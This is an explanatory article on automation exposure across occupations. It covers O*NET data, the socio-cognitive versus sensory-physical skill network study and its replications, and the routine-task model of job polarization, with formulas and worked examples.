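# Which occupations are exposed to digital automation: socio-cognitive skills, sensory-physical skills and the evidence on displaced work

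## Tasks, skills and what it means for a job to be exposed

Digital automation is the use of software and robots to do work that people would otherwise do. It reached offices and factories in the second half of the twentieth century, when computers began keeping accounts and robot arms began welding car bodies. It now also includes large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text that can write, code, analyse and carry out work on a computer. As automation spread, some occupations shrank and others grew, and researchers disagree about why.

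Part of the disagreement is over whether occupations that rely on socio-cognitive skills are in more or less danger than those that rely on sensory-physical skills. Socio-cognitive skills are used for reasoning, communicating and dealing with people, and sensory-physical skills for perceiving, moving and handling things. Both names come from a network study of US survey data. The MIT Media Lab's summary of the study, *Skillscape*, lists negotiation and mathematics among the socio-cognitive skills, and manual dexterity and low-light vision among the sensory-physical ones. People use "task", "skill" and "exposed" loosely, which makes the disagreement hard to discuss until those terms are defined.

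### Tasks and skills

Researchers on automation usually treat an occupation as a bundle of tasks. A task is a unit of work that produces some output, such as entering an invoice, changing a dressing or taping a carton shut. A skill is a capability the worker uses to do a task. Entering an invoice takes near vision, some ease with numbers and a little knowledge of accounts, and many other tasks in the same office also require ease with numbers.

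Machines take over tasks, often without using anything like the worker's skills. A dishwasher, for example, cleans plates without manual dexterity. A list of the skills in an occupation is therefore only indirect evidence of what a machine could do there, and anyone who argues from skills to vulnerability also has to show how those skills relate to tasks that machines can do. The MIT Media Lab team gives the example of a robotic arm, which lowers demand for workers with manual dexterity. The arm does this only through the tasks it can perform, and there is plenty of dexterous work it cannot do.

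Workers also divide their effort unevenly among the tasks in a job. In *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work*, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) estimated that the median occupation has 19 tasks, while the top three account for about 31% of the work on average. They used a survey of whether workers do each task and, if so, how often, on a seven-point scale. They converted each answer into a number of occurrences per year (260 for "daily", 2,080 for "hourly or more") and divided by the total for the occupation. The survey doesn't measure how long tasks take, so the estimate treats every occurrence as equally long. That probably understates rare, slow work. For example, a developer who redesigns a system twice a year, for weeks at a time, appears to spend almost no time on design.

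### What O*NET records

The survey is part of O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, which most research on automation and skills relies on. For each of about 900 occupations, O*NET lists tasks and rates how important each task is and how often workers do it. It also rates every occupation on the same long list of worker characteristics. *Data Sources and Limitations for Occupational Skills* divides these into skills (developed capacities, such as programming), abilities (enduring attributes of a person, such as trunk strength) and knowledge (organised principles and facts, such as accounting). Here, "skill" covers all three.

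A skill gets two ratings for each job. Importance is how much the skill matters to the job, and level is how much of it the job demands. Speaking is important to a receptionist and to a trial lawyer, but the lawyer needs it at a higher level. A study that uses only importance ratings will make the two jobs look more alike than they are.

O*NET collects much of its data through questionnaires completed by workers in each occupation. When workers are hard to find because the occupation is small or new, it uses occupation experts. An expert must have worked in the occupation for at least a year, have five years' experience as a worker, trainer or supervisor, and have had contact with the occupation in the past six months. Analysts also provide ratings, and O*NET's listed sources now include employers' job postings, machine learning and AI output combined with expert review.

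O*NET updates its skill and ability ratings slowly. Its *Appendix 4. Content Updates Since Release 4.0* lists new ratings for 100 occupations in release 26.0, and for 80, 90, 101 and 78 in the next four annual rounds. At that pace, updating every occupation takes about ten years. The August 2026 round was larger, with O*NET reporting new ratings for 157 occupations. O*NET also counts all 923 occupations as updated in every year from 2022 to 2025, but that count covers every category of data, including lists of related occupations, so it doesn't show how old the skill ratings are.

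Some of O*NET's task lists are visibly dated. Bookkeeping clerks are still listed as operating typewriters, and the tasks for software developers don't mention AI. O*NET's *What's New?* (2026) announces an increase from 57 to 81 questions about working conditions, including new ones on remote work and electronic monitoring, but these will arrive only in a future release. Until then, anyone who uses O*NET to score occupations is partly scoring them as they were some years ago.

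A task may disappear from an occupation's list between releases because the rule for listing tasks changed, rather than because the task was automated. Until 2024, a task stayed on the list if its relevance rating was at least 10%. Release 29.0 raised the threshold to 25%, which affected 466 task statements in 228 occupations that had no new survey that year.

### Software and robots

Software takes in information as text, numbers, images or sound and produces more information, while a robot uses sensors and motors to act on physical objects. In a warehouse, software can select which item goes in which box and print the label, but putting the item in the box takes a robot or a person. Another copy of a program costs almost nothing, whereas each additional robot has to be manufactured.

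Many recent scores of AI exposure cover only software. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, had seven AI models rate all 18,796 occupation-task pairs in O*NET. They asked the models to imagine an AI agent with a web browser and ordinary office programs but no physical sensors or actuators. Under those instructions, a task that consists mainly of physical work scores zero, even if robots can do it. A low score for a warehouse job is therefore not evidence that the job is safe from robots.

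### From exposure to job loss

Four steps lead from a capable machine to a lost job: exposure, adoption, displacement and job loss. Each can happen without the next, and researchers measure each with different data.

Exposure is a measure of how far a technology could perform or speed up an occupation's tasks. Mouchel and colleagues use a definition that Eloundou and colleagues introduced in 2023, under which a task is exposed if an AI system could at least halve the time it takes at equal quality. A task scores 1 if a general-purpose system is enough, 0 if no such saving is possible, and ½ if the saving would need further software, integration with the employer's systems or the ability to interpret images. The occupation's exposure is the average of these scores, weighted by the share of work that each task takes up:

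$$\varepsilon_k = \sum_i \pi_{k,i}\,\beta_{k,i}$$

Here $\beta_{k,i}$ is the score of task $i$ in occupation $k$ and $\pi_{k,i}$ is its share of the work. A job with half its time in tasks that score 1, a quarter in tasks that score ½ and a quarter in tasks that score 0 has an exposure of 0.5 + 0.125 + 0 = 0.625. This does not mean that AI will, or even could, automate 62.5% of the job, because when AI halves the time a task takes, someone still has to do the rest.

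The ½ is a convention. It sets how much credit a task gets for a saving that depends on software that may not exist yet, and Mouchel and colleagues call it a choice "that no data can settle". The choice matters a good deal, because the version of their index that they fitted to usage data counts fewer exposed workers than the 2023 benchmark when the weight is ½, but more when it is zero.

Adoption is the actual use of a technology in workplaces. Researchers measure it with surveys of firms and workers and with the logs of AI services. Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, has matched its users' requests to O*NET tasks. On the resulting measure, only 7.6% of the tasks that Mouchel and colleagues could match show any use. A zero may mean that nobody uses AI for the task, or that people use another company's product, which Anthropic cannot see. A task also scores zero if the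 2023 benchmark rated it unexposed, however often people bring it to Claude, so agreement between the benchmark and the usage data is partly built in.

Displacement, the transfer of tasks from workers to machines, is the step with the least data. Heavy use of a tool is not enough to establish it. A nurse who corrects a machine's draft of a patient note is still writing notes, only faster, which is augmentation. If the machine files the note and no one on the ward writes it any more, the task has been automated. Anthropic's measure partly captures this distinction by giving more weight to requests that hand a task over than to requests for help with it. Repeated surveys of what workers do would be better evidence, but O*NET's are too infrequent to catch a fast change.

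Job loss is the easiest outcome to count, because payroll records, employer surveys and censuses show how many people work in an occupation. It is also the hardest to explain, since a falling number could equally come from a recession, trade or a change in what customers want. Displacement also doesn't have to end in job loss. A clerk who no longer enters invoices may spend the time chasing late payers.

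### Four occupations

Four occupations serve as running examples, and the tasks in the table come from their O*NET profiles. O*NET does not sort tasks into socio-cognitive and sensory-physical, so the sorting here is a judgement about which skills each task mainly uses.

| Occupation (US workers, 2024) | Mainly socio-cognitive tasks | Mainly sensory-physical tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping clerk (1,613,400) | Checking figures and postings; matching order forms with invoices; preparing payroll | Operating calculators, typewriters and copy machines |
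| Software developer (1,693,800) | Analysing what users need; correcting errors in existing software; conferring with engineers on design | Hardly any; monitoring equipment comes closest |
| Hand packer (591,800) | Recording product and order information | Sealing containers with glue, fasteners or nails; moving and sorting products; loading packaging machines |
| Registered nurse (3,391,000) | Keeping patient records; teaching families about health; changing treatment plans as patients respond | Giving medication; preparing patients for examinations; conducting laboratory tests |

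The clerk's and the developer's jobs both clearly depend on socio-cognitive skills. Neither profile lists strength or dexterity among the abilities needed, and on O*NET OnLine, the database's public site, 95% of developers who responded said they sit continually or almost continually. But the work itself differs. In O*NET OnLine's *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks*, 68% of respondents call repeating the same tasks extremely important to the job, and 81% say the same of exactness. The developer's profile lists complex problem solving, systems analysis and originality, none of which appears in the clerk's.

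Hand packing is the closest of these occupations to purely physical work. O*NET OnLine lists only 12 tasks for *Packers and Packagers, Hand*, and 57% of respondents report using their hands on objects or tools almost continuously. Repetition is evidently not limited to physical work, since 64% of clerks report making repetitive motions for nearly the whole day, compared with 55% of packers.

Nursing requires both socio-cognitive and sensory-physical skills. On the 0–100 importance scale in O*NET OnLine's *Registered Nurses*, caring for others scores 99 and documenting information 97, but general physical activity scores 89, the same as making decisions, and handling objects scores 77. The abilities listed include deductive reasoning, finger dexterity and trunk strength. Even single tasks are mixed. The task rated most important is recording patients' medical information and vital signs. Software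 can store a blood pressure reading, but somebody usually has to put the cuff on. Mouchel and colleagues found mixed tasks throughout O*NET, so they had their models split each task into two to five parts and score it by the part that takes the most time.

Registered nurses also spend their working days quite differently. In the survey, a third use their hands on objects or controls almost continually, and 31% never do. A single score for the occupation averages over both groups, and a technology that does the paperwork could change one nurse's job completely and have little effect on another's.

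The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that between 2024 and 2034 employment would fall among the clerks and packers, and grow by 7% or more among the developers and by 5% to 6% among the nurses. It has since issued new projections for 2025 to 2035. Of the two occupations expected to shrink, one is socio-cognitive and the other sensory-physical, which is hard to explain by skill group alone.

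There are four views about which workers are at risk from automation. The first is that machines take over routine work, meaning mental or manual tasks that follow rules explicit enough to program. The second is that physical work is most at risk, and that reasoning and social skills protect people whose jobs depend on them. A more recent view is that LLMs have moved the risk to socio-cognitive work, since they can write and analyse but cannot do physical tasks such as packing a box. The fourth is that who loses work depends not only on exposure but also on employers' choices, customers' demand and the tasks that remain in the job.

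## How the socio-cognitive and sensory-physical split was found

The two skill groups come from *Unpacking the polarization of workplace skills*, a 2018 study by Ahmad Alabdulkareem, Morgan Frank and colleagues. They wanted to explain why US employment had grown in high-wage and low-wage occupations relative to those in the middle. Earlier researchers had mostly sorted jobs into categories chosen in advance, such as cognitive or physical, and routine or non-routine. Alabdulkareem, Frank and colleagues instead used a clustering algorithm to group skills by how often the same occupations rely on them. Frank's MIT thesis, *The Complexity of the Future of Work* (2019), sets out the method in full.

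### From ratings to two groups

The study starts from O*NET's importance ratings for 161 skills in 672 occupations, taken from the annual releases of 2010 to 2015. It does not use O*NET's level ratings. An importance rating of 0 means that workers in the occupation don't need the skill, and 1 means that it is essential. The 161 skills include some that O*NET files as work activities, such as communicating with supervisors and peers, so the list is a little wider than the definition of skill used here.

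Raw importance ratings are a poor guide to what distinguishes an occupation, because some skills matter almost everywhere. To correct for this, the researchers borrowed a ratio called revealed comparative advantage (RCA), which economists use to identify a country's key exports. It compares a skill's share of all the ratings in one occupation with its share of all the ratings in the whole economy:

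$$\mathrm{RCA}_{j,s}=\frac{x_{j,s}\,/\,\sum_{s'}x_{j,s'}}{\sum_{j'}x_{j',s}\,/\,\sum_{j',s'}x_{j',s'}}$$

Here $x_{j,s}$ is the importance of skill $s$ in occupation $j$. A ratio above 1 means the occupation relies on the skill more than occupations do overall. The researchers then say the occupation "effectively uses" the skill and set $e_{j,s}=1$. Otherwise, $e_{j,s}=0$.

The table below works through the ratio with invented ratings for four occupations and four skills. The RCA is in brackets.

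| Occupation | Mathematics | Writing | Manual dexterity | Trunk strength | Sum of ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping clerk | 0.6 (1.52) | 0.5 (1.27) | 0.2 (0.61) | 0.1 (0.35) | 1.4 |
| Software developer | 0.7 (1.91) | 0.5 (1.37) | 0.1 (0.33) | 0.0 (0.00) | 1.3 |
| Hand packer | 0.1 (0.24) | 0.1 (0.24) | 0.6 (1.71) | 0.7 (2.30) | 1.5 |
| Registered nurse | 0.4 (0.65) | 0.7 (1.13) | 0.6 (1.16) | 0.5 (1.12) | 2.2 |
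| All four | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 6.4 |

Mathematics makes up 0.6 of the clerk's 1.4 points, or 43%, compared with 1.8 of the 6.4 points in the whole table, or 28%. Dividing the first share by the second gives 1.52, so the clerk effectively uses mathematics. The nurse does not, despite a rating of 0.4, because the nurse's high ratings in other skills make mathematics a small share of the total. As a side effect, the method can leave out a skill that workers need if their occupation demands a lot of every skill.

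The next step gives every pair of skills a complementarity score, which measures how often the same occupations effectively use both:

$$\theta_{s,s'}=\frac{\sum_j e_{j,s}\,e_{j,s'}}{\max\left(\sum_j e_{j,s},\ \sum_j e_{j,s'}\right)}$$

In the toy table, two occupations (clerk and developer) effectively use mathematics, and three (clerk, developer and nurse) effectively use writing. Two use both, so the score for mathematics and writing is 2/3. Dividing by the larger count keeps a rare skill from looking closely tied to a common one just because most occupations use the common one. Dexterity and strength score 1 because the packer and the nurse use both and no other occupation uses either. Writing and dexterity score 1/3 because only the nurse uses both, and mathematics and dexterity score 0 because no occupation uses both. In the real data, according to the MIT Media Lab, mathematics and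 programming have high complementarity, while programming and explosive strength do not.

Skills can appear in the same occupations because each makes the other more productive or because people find them easy to learn together. The score does not distinguish between these reasons, or between skills that support each other and skills that could replace each other. For this sort of reason, Lei, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Rebuilding Startups*, use the 2018 formula only as a check. Their main measure uses pairs of skills held by different workers in the same firm, and it separates skills that colleagues combine from close substitutes, such as web programming and Java.

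The scores for all pairs form a network in which skills are the nodes and complementarity is the strength of the links. The researchers divided this network with the Louvain method, an algorithm that searches for groups with dense links inside them and sparse links between them. It moves skills from group to group as long as each move improves the division, and the number of groups doesn't have to be set in advance. On the toy table, the best division puts mathematics and writing in one group and dexterity and strength in the other. On the O*NET data, the method also produced two groups, which the researchers named socio-cognitive and sensory-physical.

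Frank gives two reasons to think the split is real. The complementarity scores have two peaks, one low and one high, whereas a continuum of skills would more likely produce a single peak. The division also differed significantly from what the team found in a randomised network.

### Pay, education and cities

An occupation's socio-cognitive score is the share of its importance ratings that falls on socio-cognitive skills:

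$$c_j=\frac{\sum_{s\in C}x_{j,s}}{\sum_{s\in S}x_{j,s}}$$

$C$ is the set of socio-cognitive skills and $S$ the set of all skills. The formula uses the raw ratings, so a skill counts even if the occupation doesn't "effectively use" it. In the toy table the developer scores 0.92, the clerk 0.79, the nurse 0.50 and the packer 0.13.

Occupations with higher scores tend to pay more, with a moderate correlation of 0.42 between score and annual wage. Frank (2018), in *Unpacking complexity in workplace skills*, gives examples ranging from dishwashers at $18,000 a year and taxi drivers at $23,000 to chiropractors at $80,000 and chief executives at $166,000. Socio-cognitive skills also tend to be important in occupations that require more advanced degrees, and sensory-physical skills in those that require less schooling.

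Frank also compared the socio-cognitive score with other predictors of pay. Alone, the score accounts for 15% of the variation in wages between occupations, while a measure of routine work and a set of variables for workers' education each account for 12%. The sum of an occupation's ratings across all skills accounts for 30%, so an occupation's total skill demands predict its pay better than which group of skills those demands come from. The score and the sum together account for 46%, and adding the routine and education measures raises this only to 49%. The routine measure's coefficient also falls almost to zero when the socio-cognitive score is the only other variable in the regression, so the two measures must overlap considerably.

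To calculate a city's socio-cognitive share, the researchers weighted each occupation's ratings by the number of people who do that job there. Cities with higher shares tend to have higher median household incomes, but the correlation is only 0.25. Larger cities also rely more on socio-cognitive skills. Examples include Yuma, Arizona, with a median household income of $41,000, Detroit ($52,000) and New York ($67,000).

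### Moving between the groups

If people mostly take jobs that fit the skills they already have, the division between the groups should limit which occupations they can move into. The researchers tested this with 5,400 people in the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly household survey, who reported one occupation in 2014 and a different one in 2015. They sorted these people into seven equal bands by the socio-cognitive score of their old job and compared their moves with those expected if everyone picked a new occupation at random.

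On average, people who left strongly sensory-physical jobs moved to jobs with somewhat higher scores, and people who left strongly socio-cognitive jobs moved to jobs with lower scores. Both changes were smaller than random choice would produce, and most people stayed near the end of the scale where they started.

The network also predicts which particular skills come next. For a skill that an occupation does not yet effectively use, the researchers calculated its proximity to the skills that the occupation does use:

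$$\mathrm{proximity}_{j,s}=\frac{\sum_{s'\in E_j}\theta_{s,s'}}{\sum_{s'\in S}\theta_{s,s'}}$$

$E_j$ is the set of skills that occupation $j$ effectively uses. If we leave out each skill's score with itself, the hand packer in the toy table has a proximity of 0.5 to writing and 0 to mathematics, so a packer's next job should be more likely to add writing than mathematics. In the real data, proximity predicted newly acquired skills better than either the raw rating or the RCA did. This held for workers changing jobs, for occupations whose requirements changed, and for the workforces of cities between 2010 and 2015.

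The researchers also draw a stronger conclusion, that workers in jobs with an even mix of skills get stuck there. Their evidence is that US employment has three peaks along the socio-cognitive scale, including one in the middle. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on moves. The middle peak shows that many people hold mixed jobs, but not that they have tried to leave. The survey sample can't show whether they are stuck either, because it contains only people who changed occupation. Those who left mixed jobs moved further along the scale than random choice would predict, which fits poorly with the idea that they were trapped.

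### What the study says about automation

Automation was part of the motivation for the 2018 study, but the study has no data on which machines employers installed, which tasks those machines took over or who lost work as a result. It therefore doesn't estimate displacement or any resulting job loss.

The researchers offer a hypothesis about how automation works. According to the MIT Media Lab, each technology is narrow and changes the demand for a few specific skills, and these small changes add up to unemployment, migration and redefined occupations. Frank writes that automation and offshoring probably contribute to the division between skills and the loss of middle-wage jobs. But the analysis cannot show whether the division between skills caused the change in jobs or the reverse. Frank also leaves open how a machine that performs a particular skill would alter the network. Answering that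 would require knowing what the machine costs compared with retraining a worker, and how demand responds.

A later chapter of the thesis reports separate work that does address automation. Frank clustered occupations instead of skills, again found a cognitive and a physical group, and compared them with two published sets of estimates of automation risk. The cognitive occupations had lower estimated risk in both sets. However, these estimates were forecasts made before LLMs spread in offices. The two pieces of work are easy to confuse. For example, *Structurally Conditioned Diffusion Reproduces Skills-Based Stratification* (Cantillan and Bucca, 2026) credits the 2018 study with showing that the skill groups predict exposure to automation.

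### Replications and extensions

A similar division appears in much older American records. Althobaiti, Alabdulkareem and colleagues (2022), in *Longitudinal Complex Dynamics of Labour Markets Reveal Increasing Polarisation*, used five editions of the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, the government catalogue that preceded O*NET, from 1939 to 1991. They linked occupations with similar descriptions and trained a classifier to label each one as mainly cognitive or mainly physical. They then measured how strongly occupations of each type were linked to others of the same type. The separation grew steadily over the period, even though physical jobs fell from a large majority of the listed occupations to closer to half.

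This is better evidence that the division persisted than of how it arose. The classifier learned the labels from 2018 O*NET data, using a method from the same line of research, so the researchers applied the two types to the old catalogues rather than discovering them there. The catalogues also count job titles, not workers. The researchers did not include wages or employment, and they could not separate the effects of technology from those of offshoring, regulation or reorganisation.

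China's official classification of occupations lists tasks but no skills. For *China's First Workforce Skill Taxonomy* (2020), Xu, Qin and colleagues therefore trained a statistical model on the link between tasks and skills in O*NET, used it to infer skills for 353 Chinese occupations, and applied the 2018 complementarity formula. The same two clusters appeared, but different skills connected them, chiefly mathematics, judging the quality of things and estimating quantities. Across 102 Chinese cities, the share of jobs that rely mainly on socio-cognitive skills explained 51% of the variation in output per person, while the share of people with university degrees explained 31%.

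Because the study's link between tasks and skills comes from the United States, part of the agreement results from the method. The study is better evidence that Chinese jobs combine tasks much as American jobs do than that Chinese workers' skills fall into the same groups. Chinese clerks are an exception on pay. They have fairly high socio-cognitive scores but earned about 58,000 yuan a year, only modestly more than manufacturing workers (about 51,000) and far less than professionals (about 83,000).

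In *Nested Skills in Labor Ecosystems* (2024), Hosseinioun, Neffke and colleagues added direction to the links between skills. The 2018 score is symmetric, so it can link mathematics and programming but can't show whether one depends on the other. Occupations that need programming usually need mathematics, but many that need mathematics don't need programming, so Hosseinioun and colleagues drew an arrow from mathematics to programming. Repeating this for 120 skills gave a tree that branches from general skills, such as oral expression and critical thinking, into specialised ones.

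Some specialised skills, including programming and negotiation, are "nested", meaning that they build on long chains of general skills. Others build on few general skills, and the examples given are physical or technical, such as repairing and dynamic flexibility (the ability to bend and stretch repeatedly). The researchers found that nested skills bring the largest premium in the labour market, but that most of this premium depends on having the general skills too. They also found that the gap between nested and un-nested skills widened between 2005 and 2019. This could help explain why moving from physical to socio-cognitive work is hard, since the worker may have to acquire a whole chain of skills and not just the last one. However, the researchers derived these chains from the requirements of occupations, so the order in which people learn the skills is an inference.

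Cantillan and Bucca used the two groups to study how skill requirements spread. They took O*NET data for 873 occupations from 2015 to 2024, found cases where one occupation effectively used a skill and another did not, and checked whether the second had started to use it by 2024. This gave 17.3 million combinations of two occupations and a skill.

| Type of requirement | Rate of spread to better-paid occupations | Rate of spread to worse-paid occupations |
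|---|---|---|
| Socio-cognitive | 20.7% | 14.9% |
| Sensory-physical | 10.3% | 19.5% |

Cantillan and Bucca give the example of nursing occupations, which took on more of the clinical informatics and digital record-keeping that administrative health jobs already required, while nurses' physical care skills did not spread to those jobs. After they controlled for how similar the occupations were and for fixed differences between them, socio-cognitive requirements faced about the same resistance in both directions, but the strong downward pull on sensory-physical requirements remained.

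If this pattern is right, the content of well-paid and badly paid jobs could keep growing more different even if machines replace no one. But the idea that skills "spread" between occupations is an interpretation, because nobody observed one occupation copying another. A single newly adopted skill also counts once for every occupation that already used it. O*NET updates slowly, so a change recorded in 2024 may have happened years earlier.

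### Objections to the two groups

One objection is that two groups are too few. Civil engineers and doctors are both highly educated and well paid for cognitive work, yet neither could easily do the other's job. Frank's own results support this objection. A model that predicted how many workers move between pairs of occupations, using only the number of people employed in each, explained about 15% of the variation. Adding broad categories of cognitive, physical, routine and non-routine work did not improve the model, but adding individual skills raised the figure to 25%. In O*NET data on 120 skills, *Unraveling Human Capital Complexity* (Lee, Jeong and Lee, 2025) found three communities rather than two: general, cognitive and physical.

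The two groups are only a summary of the network, and the links between individual skills provide more detail. The researchers did not choose the number of groups. But people who cite the study in debates about automation usually cite the summary, which puts bookkeeping clerks and software developers in the same group.

A second complaint is that the socio-cognitive group combines negotiation with mathematics. The method groups them because the same occupations tend to need both, which is all it measures. That is a good reason when studying pay and job changes, but a much weaker one when studying automation, because a machine that can do the mathematics may be no use in negotiation, and social skills may protect a job for separate reasons. Other groupings separate the two. *Mapping job fitness and skill coherence into wages* describes a network of 68 O*NET skills in which scientific and technical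 skills are largely separate from communication and the humanities. That network uses O*NET's skill and knowledge lists and leaves out abilities such as strength, which suggests that the main dividing line depends partly on which items researchers include.

Frank's work on cities shows why the difference could matter. When skills were grouped into ten types, cities rich in computational and analytical skills had much lower forecasts of job disruption from automation (a correlation of −0.88), but the correlation for relational skills was only −0.26. A single socio-cognitive score would have hidden this contrast. Like the earlier forecasts, these were made before LLMs, and they don't show which skills actually protected anyone.

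Finally, many occupations mix the two kinds of skill. Xu and colleagues class farming as sensory-physical work, but only 40 of the 71 skills they list for farmers belong to that cluster. The score partly accounts for this because it is continuous, so mixed jobs fall near the middle. But it can't show whether a job uses the two kinds of skill in separate tasks or in the same one, as when a nurse takes and records a patient's blood pressure.

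## The view that machines replace routine work of either kind

In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) proposed that whether machines replace people at a task depends on whether it is routine, meaning that it follows programmable rules, and not on whether it is mental or manual. This would explain why computers took over much of the traditional work of bookkeeping clerks but created most of the work of software developers, although both occupations depend on socio-cognitive skills. It would also explain why robot arms weld car bodies while people still clean offices, although both tasks are physical.

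### What counts as routine

Autor and colleagues call a task routine if people can set out the rules for doing it, whether or not it is easy, dull or frequent. Their examples include monitoring the temperature of a steel finishing line and moving a windscreen into place on an assembly line. Driving through city traffic and reading the handwriting on a cheque are non-routine because, although most adults find both easy, nobody in 2003 could set out the rules for doing them.

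The definition helps explain why office work grew for a century and then declined. Nineteenth-century technology sharply increased the demand for clerks because it produced more information but could not process it. Computers also increased clerical work, but they could do it themselves.

Dividing each of the two skill groups into routine and non-routine work gives four categories. Most of the occupations below come from *Global distribution of non routine work* (Lewandowski, 2022), which uses the labels "cognitive" and "manual". The last two columns match those labels only roughly.

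| | Mainly socio-cognitive | Mainly sensory-physical |
|---|---|---|
| **Routine** | Office clerks, bookkeeping clerks, cashiers. Expected effect: easy to automate | Machine operators, assemblers. Expected effect: easy to automate |
| **Non-routine** | Engineers, software developers, managers. Expected effect: computers make workers more productive | Drivers, construction workers, cooks, waiters. Expected effect: hard or unprofitable to automate |

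Some occupations are difficult to place. Hand packers repeat the same movements, but the rules for gripping objects are hard to write down if each object has a different shape. Nurses have tasks in at least three of the cells. Waiters are in the physical column, although much of their work is dealing with people. Lewandowski counts locksmiths as routine manual workers, although there is hardly a fixed procedure for opening a jammed lock.

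### The model

Autor and colleagues turned the idea into a model of an economy in which output $Q$ requires both routine and non-routine work:

$$Q=(L_R+C)^{1-\beta}\,L_N^{\beta}$$

$L_R$ is routine labour, $L_N$ is non-routine labour and $C$ is computer capital. The weight $\beta$, between 0 and 1, measures the importance of non-routine work. Adding $C$ to $L_R$ means that computers can fully replace people in routine tasks. Multiplying the result by $L_N$ means that more routine work, whether done by people or computers, makes non-routine work more valuable.

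The only thing that changes in the model is the price of computing, $\rho$, which keeps falling. Since employers can buy the same routine work from a machine, the wage for a unit of routine work must equal $\rho$. Employers respond to cheaper computing by using more routine work for each unit of non-routine work. If $\theta=(L_R+C)/L_N$ is that ratio and $w_N$ and $w_R$ are the two wages, then:

$$\frac{\partial\ln\theta}{\partial\ln\rho}=\frac{\partial\ln(w_N/w_R)}{\partial\ln\rho}=-\frac{1}{\beta}$$

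If $\beta$ is ½ and the price of computing halves, the routine wage halves, the non-routine wage doubles, and the economy uses four times as much routine work per unit of non-routine work. A worker who can do two units of routine work in the time it takes to do one unit of non-routine work would choose routine work if the two wages started out equal. After the change, routine work pays a quarter as much per unit as non-routine work, so the worker switches. People therefore do less routine work, even though the economy uses more of it relative to non-routine work.

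Every worker in the model supplies the same amount of labour and moves to whichever kind of task pays better, so the model describes displacement and changes in pay but not unemployment. It also leaves out non-routine manual work, because Autor and colleagues thought that computers did little to replace it or make it more productive. The model therefore can't by itself explain why jobs such as cleaning grew.

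The view that machines replace routine work leads to testable predictions. Industries that relied heavily on routine work before computers arrived should have invested more heavily in computers. They should then have reduced routine labour and increased non-routine labour by more than other industries did. Occupations that adopted computers quickly should have changed in the same way.

### Testing the predictions

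To test this, Autor and colleagues combined census and household survey data for 1960 to 1998 with ratings from the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, O*NET's predecessor. They chose one rating for each kind of task and converted it to a percentile of the 1960 workforce, so the average worker started at 50. The table shows how far the average moved as people shifted between occupations.

| Kind of task | Rating used | Change, 1970–1998 (percentile points) |
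|---|---|---|
| Non-routine analytic | Mathematical reasoning | +6.8 |
| Non-routine interactive | Directing, controlling and planning activities | +11.5 |
| Routine cognitive | Working to set limits, tolerances or standards | −8.7 |
| Routine manual | Finger dexterity | −4.3 |

Non-routine manual work, measured by coordination of eye, hand and foot, fell in every decade and fastest in the 1960s, before computers were common.

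The prediction about adoption also held. Among 140 industries, those whose routine share was 10 percentage points higher in 1960 ranked about 19 percentile points higher in computer use by 1997. But the routine share accounted for only 10% of the variation in adoption.

The timing is stronger evidence, because both kinds of routine work were increasing in the 1960s and declined only later. The shift towards non-routine work was small in the 1960s, accelerated in each later decade and was concentrated in industries that computerised rapidly. It also occurred among workers at every level of education, so the growing number of graduates cannot be the main reason for it. Autor and colleagues estimated that the changes in tasks could explain 60% of the rise in relative demand for college-educated workers between 1970 and 1998. Almost half of that effect came from changes in tasks within the same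 occupations.

The measure of routine manual work is the weakest because it uses finger dexterity, a sensory-physical skill that surgeons need as much as assemblers do. A fall in the measure shows that fewer people worked in occupations that require dexterity, but not necessarily that manual work that follows rules declined.

### Routine task intensity

Later researchers usually combine such ratings into an index of routine task intensity (RTI). Autor and Dorn (2009), in *This Job is "Getting Old"*, used a simple version, the logarithm of an occupation's routine score divided by its manual score. Both scores run from 0 to 10 and describe the occupation in 1980, and "manual" here means non-routine manual work. In a 2013 paper on low-skill service jobs, Autor and Dorn also subtracted a term for abstract work, such as problem-solving and management:

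$$\mathrm{RTI}_k=\ln T^R_k-\ln T^M_k-\ln T^A_k$$

Occupation $k$ has routine, manual and abstract scores $T^R_k$, $T^M_k$ and $T^A_k$. The invented scores below illustrate the effect of the extra term.

| Occupation | Routine | Manual | Abstract | 2009 index | 2013 index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping clerk | 8 | 1 | 3 | ln 8 − ln 1 = 2.08 | ln 8 − ln 1 − ln 3 = 0.98 |
| Software developer | 4 | 1 | 9 | ln 4 − ln 1 = 1.39 | ln 4 − ln 1 − ln 9 = −0.81 |

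The developer looks fairly routine on the 2009 index only because the job has little manual work. The 2013 index separates the two occupations, which the socio-cognitive score does not do well.

Of the 330 occupations in the data, six of the ten most routine on the 2009 index were clerical or accounting jobs, and several others involved repetitive physical motion. Of the ten least routine, four were in-person service jobs and the rest involved driving.

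### Which occupations shrank and which grew

Between 1980 and 2005, US employment grew fastest at both ends of the wage scale, a pattern known as job polarization. Autor and Dorn ranked occupations by their average wage in 1980 and divided them into tenths. The lowest-paid and highest-paid tenths grew by 10% to 25% relative to total employment, while the second to sixth tenths shrank. Goos, Manning and Salomons found that low-paid occupations expanded relative to middle-paid ones in all 16 European countries they studied, and high-paid occupations did so in 14.

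Autor and Dorn's 2013 paper reports how each type of job's share of US employment changed between 1980 and 2005. The share of machine operators and assemblers fell most, from 9.9% to 4.6%. Clerical and retail sales jobs fell from 22.2% to 20.4%. Managers, professionals and technicians, together with finance and public safety workers, rose from 31.6% to 40.9%. Service occupations, such as cleaners, hairdressers and home health aides, rose from 9.9% to 12.9%.

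These figures broadly fit the routine view, but the clerical and sales group declined much less than the machine operators, even though both groups contain plenty of routine work. A group of mostly non-routine physical jobs, including transport, construction, repair, mining and farming, also fell from 21.6% to 18.2%, while low-paid work grew mainly in services.

Autor and Dorn also used workers' ages to identify occupations in decline. When an occupation shrinks, young people stop entering it and older workers tend to stay, because their experience is worth less elsewhere. The average age of workers rose by 3.3 years between 1980 and 2005, and by about 0.6 years more in occupations one standard deviation more routine than average. This suggests that much of the adjustment came from hiring fewer young people, which counts of total employment would not show.

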